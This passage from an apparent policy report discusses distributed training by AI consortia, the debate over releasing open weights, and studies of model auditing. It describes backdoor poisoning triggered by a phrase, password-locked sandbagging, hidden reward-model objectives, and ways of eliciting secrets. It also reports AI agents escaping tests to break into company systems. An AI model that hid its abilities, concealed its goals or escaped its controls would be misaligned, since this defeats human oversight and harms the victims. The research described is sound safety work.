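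For a consortium, that penalty could cancel almost half of the time saved by adding a second machine. In the example run from the cost calculations, adding Alps to Jupiter would cut the time from 20 months to about 14 with no penalty, but only to a little over 16 if the run needed 20% more compute. The penalty could easily be larger or smaller for a model of that size, because Prime Intellect measured it on a tiny one.

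### Newer methods

Later methods reduce the data sent, the waiting or both. SparseLoCo sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and stores each in 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. Each site keeps a record of the changes it didn't send and adds most of that record to its next calculation, so small changes aren't simply lost. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that this makes the data exchanged more than 146 times smaller.

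Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard (2026) announced for Google DeepMind in April, lets groups of chips run at their own pace, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. NeuronFeed reports that it needed 0.84 gigabits a second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary data-parallel training. Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. According to The Daily Pac (2026), models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for conventional training. These scores are the best evidence that training at several sites can cause only a small loss of quality, though one company ran all the sites.

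The same account describes a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures. Decoupled DiLoCo did useful training 88% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary method. If that holds on real machines, Decoupled DiLoCo might benefit large clusters even inside one building.

Sites can also exchange updates with only a few others at a time, a method called gossip. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) reports results competitive with DiLoCo. The more recent *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) combines gossip with compressed messages, and training keeps its speed when a link temporarily slows down. Gossip would suit a consortium with many members and uneven connections. With only three or four large sites, it is probably simpler for each site to exchange updates with all the others.

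### The largest runs

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Computers | Training FLOP | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6.0 × 10²² | No matching single-site run |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | Test scores close to those of two single-site models |
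| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 computers, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | Loss close to that of a single-site run |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | 48 A100s in five US data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Too little training to judge |

(Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The operation counts use the formula of 6 × weights × tokens.)

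Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens in a DiLoCo-style run while computers joined and left. The computers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8 minutes exchanging updates. For INTELLECT-2, the company distributed only the reinforcement learning, starting from a model that Alibaba had already trained. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because many of the machines only generate trial answers, which are small enough to send over ordinary connections. A consortium could therefore do its pre-training at one site and use the members' other machines for post-training.

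Training Covenant-72B took more operations than any other run in the table. Its organisers let anyone with suitable hardware take part and used a blockchain, a shared public record, to coordinate the work and reward participants. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 of them in a typical round. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, a fully open model with 65 billion weights. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different training data and methods, so the scores can't isolate the effect of training at several sites. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark notes that Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it in 2026 is still far from the frontier.

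Lidin and colleagues also report that exchanges took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with their compression method each participant would have to upload about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes at that speed. The connections may have been faster than stated, or the limit may have applied to each GPU. National computing centres with a 10-gigabit link could send that much in two seconds, so they could exchange updates more often or compress them less.

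Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B divide the model itself, giving each computer a few of its layers. A small computer can then help train a model too large for its memory, but the computers have to pass intermediate results to one another throughout every step. Avraham and colleagues shrink these messages about a hundredfold. They trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days while computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. They got 63% as much training per unit of computing power as they would have with H100s in a data centre.

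Comparing Orion-100B with Covenant-72B by the sizes in their names is misleading. Cruz says in *Orion-100B* that his company, Macrocosmos, meant the run only to show that the system worked and stopped it after about two days because of the cost. At the speed he reports, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years.

None of these runs was close to frontier scale. Training Covenant-72B took slightly more operations than training BLOOM on one French supercomputer in 2022, about a thirteenth as many as Apertus, and roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ in the cost calculations. Scaling up may be easier for a consortium of governments than for volunteers, because it would have a few large sites with fast links. The European supercomputers would be a good place to test this. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* describes a plan to train a model with 32 billion weights on several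 of them, and the project received 800,000 node-hours (hours of one computer's time) on LUMI in Finland from November 2025. This plan is much closer to the Oxford memo's proposal than a network of home computers is.

### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is an attempt to train a model across institutions in different countries that want to keep their data. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is its chief science advisor. A design note from Project Tapestry (2026) describes a method similar to DiLoCo. Each member trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, then sends the change in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and returns a new shared model. Members can then adapt the shared model into versions that they own.

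The first result came on 1 September 2026. The organisers report in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* that four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models in two trials, and that all the training data stayed where it was. India's government-backed BharatGen programme and Monash University in Australia ran one of the trials, according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026).

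The organisers also reported that halving the number of exchanges, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. This is a much bigger effect than the DiLoCo experiments would suggest. One possible reason is that those experiments divided up a single collection of English web pages, while institutions in India and Australia may have very different text, which would make their copies drift apart faster. It's hard to tell how serious "a third worse" is, because the organisers' summary doesn't include the model sizes, the number of tokens or the loss. More frequent exchanges may remedy the problem without adding much idle time. In the example with 70 billion weights, exchanging every 250 steps instead of every 500 would raise the idle time from about 2% to 4%.

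Unequal computers caused another problem. The Indian site had more GPUs and a faster network, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from Australia. As a result, its model gained little from the Australian site's training. Jupiter has more than twice as many GPUs as Alps, so the same thing could happen between them unless the coordinator gave each machine a suitable amount of work. This seems solvable, since Avraham and colleagues found in tests with a model of about a billion weights that training still worked when the computers' speeds differed by a factor of ten.

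Training the models further on culturally relevant text changed their answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change how they behaved in open-ended use. This is the most awkward finding, because many countries would join to get a model that reflects their values, and a government could easily take better survey answers as proof that it had one.

In one favourable result, local training continued when another site disconnected. The AI Alliance's findings also show that it still has to work out how often unequal sites should exchange updates, which makes it hard to accept its claim elsewhere on the project's page that "the science is ready" and only coordination remains. The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin a frontier-scale effort in summer 2027 or later, if it has enough computing, data and money.

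### Letting a data owner withdraw

When sites average their updates, every site's data can affect every weight. If a hospital wants to withdraw its data, the other sites can't subtract its contribution exactly, because each later round built on it. They would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the hospital joined and repeat the training without its data.

FlexOlmo, a mixture-of-experts model from Ai2, avoids this by keeping each owner's contribution in a separate part of the model, called an expert. Each owner starts with a copy of a public model, keeps its weights fixed, and trains a new expert alongside them on private data. Ai2 can then add the experts to one shared model, in which a component called a router chooses the experts that process each piece of text. An owner's data affects only its own expert and the settings for choosing it, so deleting those parts removes the contribution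 without retraining the rest.

Peddie reports that owners can train alone and at different times, see when their contributions are active and deactivate them whenever they like. They don't need fast links to one another or computers of similar speed. But somebody has to train the public model first, which would be the most expensive part of a consortium's work. FlexOlmo is therefore better suited to adding specialised knowledge to an existing model than to building one from scratch.

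Withdrawal also conflicts with open release, because a company that has downloaded the full model can keep using the withdrawn expert. A consortium could promise real withdrawal only for experts it kept on its own computers, which would leave part of the model closed.

### A faulty or hostile member

The runs provide good evidence that training can continue when computers drop out. Computers that stay connected but send bad updates are a different problem. In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened a run to anyone, and Cruz says it failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks.

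Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet to check participants' updates. For a sample of participants, it measured the model's loss before and after adding each one's update. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text, which helped catch people who copied someone else's work. It scaled the updates so that one unusually large change couldn't dominate the average. These checks make sense when the main worry is that people will collect rewards without doing the training.

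A member of an international consortium might have a different aim, such as training the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The model would behave normally on other text, so the update might lower the loss and pass Gauntlet's tests. The run's good benchmark scores don't show whether anybody tried this. Known members with contracts and reputations to protect have more reason to behave than anonymous ones, but a government's intelligence agency may be willing to take the risk.

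Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration program, rejects updates below a minimum quality and limits each member's influence. The limit would make sabotage harder, though a small change repeated over many rounds could still have an effect. On its technical website, the AI Alliance says it is also considering secure aggregation, which combines encrypted updates so that the coordinator sees only their total. This protects members' data but makes it much harder to check which member sent a bad update. Trusted hardware might let a program check each update without showing it to anyone, but members would then have to trust the hardware and the program.

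### Auditing data that never leaves its owner

Keeping the data in place doesn't guarantee its privacy. The Tapestry design note cites research in which attackers reconstructed training examples from gradients. The note argues that sending a combined change after hundreds of steps is safer, because each example has less influence on the result. That is plausible, but the note offers no measurement, and the AI Alliance has left analyzing such leaks to a working group. A finished model can also repeat parts of its training text word for word.

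This privacy makes auditing harder. Even if the consortium releases the weights, an auditor can't search the hidden text for pirated books or instructions for making weapons. Tapestry asks contributors to describe where their data came from, how it is licensed and whether it includes personal information. These descriptions are useful, but an auditor would still have to check them.

Agora would create almost the reverse problem. Pluralis-8B was trained on a dataset that anyone can inspect, but Agora gives each computer only part of the model, and its designers want to make it impossible for any participant to extract the complete weights. This would reduce free riding but would also prevent white-box audits unless the designers made an exception for auditors.

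The owner of private data could let an auditor examine it without taking it away. The auditor would run a search program on the owner's computers and leave with only the results, such as the number of exam questions found. To stop the owner from cleaning up the files before the visit, the consortium could require a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset before training. Any later change to the files would change the fingerprint.

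The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the owner trained on those files, or only on them. To check this, the auditor could choose a few rounds at random, start from the saved weights and repeat the training on the owner's machines to see whether it produced nearly the same update. If a site had trained for 200 rounds, repeating two would take 1% of its original computing time. The site would have to save its starting weights, its settings and the order of its text, and the auditor would have to choose the rounds only after training. Small differences between repeated calculations are normal on GPUs, so the members would also have to agree beforehand on how close the match must be.

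## The evidence on the risks of releasing the weights

A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can block certain requests, watch for suspicious customers or withdraw the model, but a consortium that has published a model's weights can do none of this to the copies people have downloaded. So before the release, the consortium has to find out how dangerous the model is and decide how much danger it will accept.

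### The dispute over open weights

The industry argued about this in July 2026, after Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning some Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Jensen Huang published the letter that Recht responded to, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Mistral. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic didn't.

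The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights when they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still think openness may make AI safer, because many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. For example, the Manhattan Institute cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. Black-box access would have been enough to notice that pattern, but public weights let anyone repeat the test on the same version.

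In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the argument from scrutiny applies to open-source software but mostly not to weights. A programmer can read software, find a mistake and send every user a correction. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and people may keep using a faulty copy after the developer has fixed the original. Publishing the training data and code would make a model easier to inspect, but it wouldn't fix the faulty copies people already have.

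The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The best evidence comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July, when AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked some of the requests. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Shivam in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Closed developers could avoid some of these refusals by approving security teams in advance, but a team without approval would still face them in an emergency.

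Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccinating people against it would take years. Software companies can often fix a flaw much faster, so a consortium might reasonably accept more risk from hacking than from biology.

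Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories add that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These benefits are real, but they don't make a dangerous model safer. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that the companies also have money at stake, since Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models. Artzi (2026) adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that academics, himself included, have an interest too, because their research depends on open models.

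Amodei opposes a ban on open weights. He points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mowshowitz thinks frontier models with open weights are unsafe and can't be made safe, because users can easily remove the safeguards.

Many users already remove safeguards from open models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have explicitly trained to lack safeguards. He also reports that people who generate sexual images of children prefer open models, which they can run offline with little moderation. This doesn't prove that open language models will cause a catastrophe, but a consortium can't expect a model to keep refusing harmful requests after its weights are released.

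AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the burden of proof should fall on people who want restrictions. Governments would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if the evidence made them confident that it posed an unacceptable risk they couldn't reduce at lower cost. Other organisations can also prevent harm, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or blocking criminals' payments. In August 2025, the commentary described the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as negligible, but that claim is harder to defend now. Shivam reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first ransomware operation that an AI agent had carried out from beginning to end.

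Even this commentary would accept a rule that developers must obtain an outside evaluation before release. The two sides therefore agree more about testing than about bans. They would disagree about whether to release a model or wait if its evaluation results were unclear.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often ask for evidence of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. ComplexDiscovery traces the idea's place in the policy debate to a 2023 Stanford brief led by Rishi Bommasani.

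As an invented example, suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to break into hospital networks and would succeed 12 times with the consortium's model. If they would succeed 11 times with the best model already public, the release adds one break-in a year. If they would succeed only 5 times with that public model, the release adds 7.

A consortium that leads the open field therefore can't defend its release by pointing to similar open models, because there aren't any. But its lead may be short. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that the best Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute. If the consortium matched the best closed model and other open developers caught up in 4–7 months, its release would add a total of two to four break-ins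 in the example.

AISI's figures come from tasks such as finding flaws in software and breaking into web applications, so they don't cover biology or measure how many real attacks a model would make possible. The lag could grow again if American companies became better at stopping Chinese developers from distilling their models. Epoch AI's general figure of about four months is at the low end of AISI's range, but a consortium shouldn't assume that a dangerous ability will spread on the same schedule as average test scores.

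Small additions to risk can also accumulate. If seven developers in a row each release a model that adds one break-in, the total rises from 5 to 12, and each can truthfully say that its release made little difference. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well as the added risk. In the example, the consortium could refuse to release any model that would allow more than ten break-ins, even if it added only one.

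Some arguments for tolerating open weights also depend on open models staying behind closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open models pose a limited threat of AI takeover, and notes that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. A consortium whose open models reached the frontier would close that gap.

The benefits of release also depend on what is already public, since a new model adds little capability if similar ones are available. The consortium may therefore have the strongest case for releasing a fully open model slightly behind the best open-weight ones. This would give attackers almost nothing new, while researchers would still gain the model's data and records.

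### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked whether attackers could train the model further to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

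Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested what an attacker could turn the model into with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the resources to build a similar model from scratch. They removed almost all of the model's refusals without reducing its general ability, then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking competitions.

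They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, that version performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

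The hacking version barely improved on the original and scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High in either field, and the company released it.

Testing what attackers could make of the model was sensible, because testing only the released version would mostly have measured its refusals. But the comparisons may overstate or understate what gpt-oss added to the public's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so gpt-oss may have added less than it seemed to. They also compared its biology results with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers might get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards. If those safeguards worked well, gpt-oss added more than that comparison suggests.

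A consortium could copy the method but not rely on the result. Less than a year after the version trained for hacking failed in simulated networks, agents built on newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

The computing for such a test would be affordable. A million dollars is about 0.1% of the $0.95 billion final run in the cost calculations, and ten million is about 1%. Finding qualified people might be harder, because OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods, and public teams have the least experience in that area. If the consortium's testers were less skilled than a future attacker, they could easily conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

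### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed biology text that might be relevant to weapons. Their strongest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up 8% to 9% of all documents. Another version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones.

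The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related science, because asking for real weapons instructions would have been dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pre-training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on harmless text also removed some of those safeguards, so an ordinary user could have removed them by accident, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

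Filtering has a serious gap, though, because the model can still use the missing information if someone gives it a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without the model. They added another safeguard that made the model worse at using these documents, but no combination of defences resisted every attack they tried.

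The experiment was also small. Each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train (6 × weights × tokens), roughly 280 times fewer than Apertus and 22,000 times fewer than the example run. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from other science. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 300 million tokens isn't large in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good material, since even the harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

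OpenAI tried a milder approach, cutting the amount of some biological text in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but this had little effect. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. A consortium would probably have to remove nearly all the relevant text, including some useful to ordinary biologists.

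Filtering is less promising for hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that the hacking version of gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. If hacking depends mainly on general skill, a filter couldn't remove it without making the model worse at ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better for precise facts than for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a crime.

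The computation needed for filtering shouldn't stop anyone from doing it. Filtering took less than 1% of the operations used in training, and the share would be smaller for a larger model because the work depends on the amount of text, not the number of weights. A fully open project would have difficulty deciding what to publish. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept the removed text private. If a consortium published everything it had removed, it would give attackers a ready-made collection of useful material, so it would have to show that part of the data only to trusted auditors.

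If members kept their data on their own sites, as in Project Tapestry, each would also have to run the filter itself. If even one site filtered carelessly, the shared model could learn the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out.

Better methods may come soon. Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio on what Amodei calls "modular training strategies" for safer open-weight models. Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If developers could confine those capabilities to a removable part of a model, a consortium could release the rest, much as FlexOlmo's data owners can withdraw an expert. But Amodei says only that there "may be" promising methods, which is too uncertain a basis for a release plan.

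### Conditions for release

The US government has begun to review the most capable models before release, but open-weight models appear to be exempt, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Brew suggests that one reason may be that a review would have little effect, since people can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. But the fact that people can remove the safeguards is a reason to test the model without them, as OpenAI did.

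Tech Policy Press argues that open models need tests as strict as those for closed ones. Its example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version. Meta will have less control over that version, which would be a strange reason to exempt it from review.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to encourage developers to submit their models for independent risk evaluation. Closed developers would get a safe harbor from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they could work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after each had passed the evaluation.

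The developers seem to want this protection. Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems, because the law is unclear. It is unclear whether the protection is worth releasing a regular series of models. The institute accepts that the released models would have to be better than Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property, and that few models may meet all three conditions.

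Much would also depend on what happened after a failed evaluation. A company that kept the safe harbor without having to release anything would have a reason to submit models likely to fail, while one that lost the safe harbor would have a reason to hide dangerous abilities from the evaluator. A better rule might require the company to release an older or smaller model instead. The same rule would suit a consortium, which could keep its schedule without publishing its most dangerous model.

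Delaying a release helps most with cyber risks. A consortium could give software companies access to a new model several months early, so they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get the weights. Mowshowitz expects open models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model, within a year, so defenders have to work quickly even if the consortium delays its release. A delay of a few months would help much less with biological risks if Amodei is right that defences take years.

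Access can also increase in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends basing each decision on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, and restricting access where misuse is a credible threat. A consortium could begin with an API, then let researchers inspect the weights on its own computers, and publish them only if it found nothing alarming. It could still withdraw access during the first two stages if it discovered a danger.

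Sending copies to selected institutions would be riskier. Mowshowitz supports giving researchers white-box access without public release, but warns against repeating what Meta did with its first Llama model, whose weights leaked after Meta gave download links to many people. Training at several sites creates the same risk before any release. In DiLoCo, each site has a complete copy of the model, so a single member that disagreed with a decision to withhold the weights could publish them. A consortium that might need to withhold its model should probably train it at one secure site, or use a method that prevents members from extracting all the weights.

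### What the consortium owes its funders

A consortium that promises an open model and then withholds it has broken its promise, even if it had good reasons. It can avoid this by promising to release the model unless it fails specified tests. The agreement would have to set out the tests, the pass marks and the choice of evaluator before anyone paid. LAION's petition had no such rule, so its supporters could have had very different expectations about when a model would be withheld.

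The possibility of a failed test needn't scare funders away. In the earlier example, ten companies each paid $110 million for a model worth $300 million to each of them. If there were a one-in-three chance of withholding the model, and a withheld model were worth nothing, joining would still be worth $200 million on average. The chance would have to exceed 63% before a company expected to lose money. (This ignores the option of letting others pay, which is attractive in any case.)

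Withholding the weights would hurt some funders more than others. A government that mainly wants a secure supply could still use the model through the consortium's own computers, but a company that wants to run it on private data in its own building couldn't. Scientists could still get the code, most of the training data and the records of failed experiments, although the consortium would have to check whether these would help someone recreate the dangerous part.

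Some members might prefer that the model fail the test. If they could keep using a withheld model while the public couldn't, they would have an advantage over every competitor that hadn't paid, and the free-rider problem would disappear. A chipmaker that profits from widespread use might instead push for a lenient test. The members therefore shouldn't decide whether the model passes. The agreement could also forbid them to use a withheld model commercially, which would remove most of the temptation.

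It should also require regular retests, because marginal risk changes as other developers release models and defenders fix flaws. A model that failed in January might pass in August because other open models had caught up, though fewer people would need it by then.

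## Tests of what auditors find with different kinds of access

Any release rule of this kind depends on evaluators finding what is wrong with a model. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued from a survey of techniques that black-box access isn't enough for this. Since then, researchers have hidden aims, secrets and abilities in models and counted how often auditors found them.

### Which questions each kind of access can answer

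An auditor with black-box access can prove that a model has a fault by finding an input that triggers it. Proving that it has no such fault is practically impossible, because there are far too many inputs to try. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservatives and liberals whatever each group wants to hear. An auditor could compare hundreds of answers, find no difference, and still have missed the prompts on which the answers differ. With white-box access, the auditor could also train a small program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't do it, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. (The program might also just be a bad one, so this is strong evidence at best.)

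Auditors can also find faults faster when they have access to the weights. They can use the calculation that guides changes to the weights during training to change a prompt instead, so that a harmful answer becomes more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would never think to type. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on an open model and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones.

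With black-box access, an auditor also can't tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it. This matters a great deal for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors investigate causes. Researchers searching widely used public datasets found hateful material and material related to child abuse that earlier checks had missed. A developer's code and settings can save an auditor weeks of preparation for fine-tuning, and its internal test results show which areas the developer has already tested.

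In principle, white-box access can only help an auditor, who can still run every black-box test, but auditors have limited time and can waste it on a poor tool. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internal activity are imperfect, and that people, or programs guided by people, have written some of the best attacks on language models without access to the weights.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

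*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. One of these flaws was a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged there. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also began to exploit flaws that had appeared only in the documents, so they concluded that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

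Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the model's aim, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, didn't.

Between them, the winning teams tried prompts designed to get around the model's secrecy, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to respond to one subject. If a feature related to reward models became active while the model was writing a recipe, that would be a strong clue, and searching the training data for the same subject would lead to the invented documents. The fourth team could notice strange recipes but had no documents to explain them.

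This result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. The test also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. The data may have mattered more, since it contained documents that almost revealed the answer. A real model, by contrast, might learn a bad goal from millions of ordinary examples, none of which describes that goal.

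The test also included no harmless model, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A team that suspected every model would have had an advantage.

### Concealed abilities

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, did include harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means scoring below one's true ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In their test, a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones.

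The red team gave each sandbagging model a "password" that restored its full ability, to prove that it was only hidden. One of these models, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated a Llama model with 8 billion unless its input began with certain unused symbols. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list of 11, it answered 8 without the password and 11 with it. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. The red team also trained two of the harmless models to behave oddly, for example by overusing double negatives or switching languages.

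The blue team had the weights from the start but couldn't train the models during the first phase, which allowed 160 hours of work in total. It relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying new prompts, and classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Looking inside the models would have helped somewhat. The team's probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But they also raised false alarms about the odd habits, so the team didn't trust them.

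In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer improved its scores so much that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of one harmless model. But it lost confidence in its correct judgement about Oak, so it finished with two correct judgements out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Training Oak on the hacking exercises would probably have revealed its sandbagging, but the team ran out of time.

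The 240 hours come to only 48 per model, and an auditor hired to examine one model might have several times as long. The test was also harder than most real audits because the red team was trying to fool the auditors. It is therefore a better guide to auditing a dishonest developer than to auditing an honest one whose model has an accidental fault.

In thorough tests after the game, Taylor and colleagues restored the full ability of both sandbagging models by training them on one correct answer. Some harmless models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. But a consortium that only needs to know how dangerous its model could become can train the model on a few correct answers and then test it, without having to detect sandbagging. OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale with gpt-oss. Taylor and colleagues warn that their passwords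 may have made the models easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for some other reason.

### Where simple methods did better

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a particular word, a coded instruction and the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from what each method revealed.

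One of the two most successful methods was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In the other, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Its training to keep the secret applies mainly to its own replies, so it often reveals the secret when writing as the user. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender, though guessing the gender would succeed half the time. Neither worked well with the secret word.

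The white-box methods usually helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the model's internal activity. In an earlier draft of the paper, white-box methods looked much better at finding the secret word, but the researchers had trained those models almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which left unusually clear traces. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage disappeared. Other tests on specially trained models may exaggerate the value of white-box access for the same reason.

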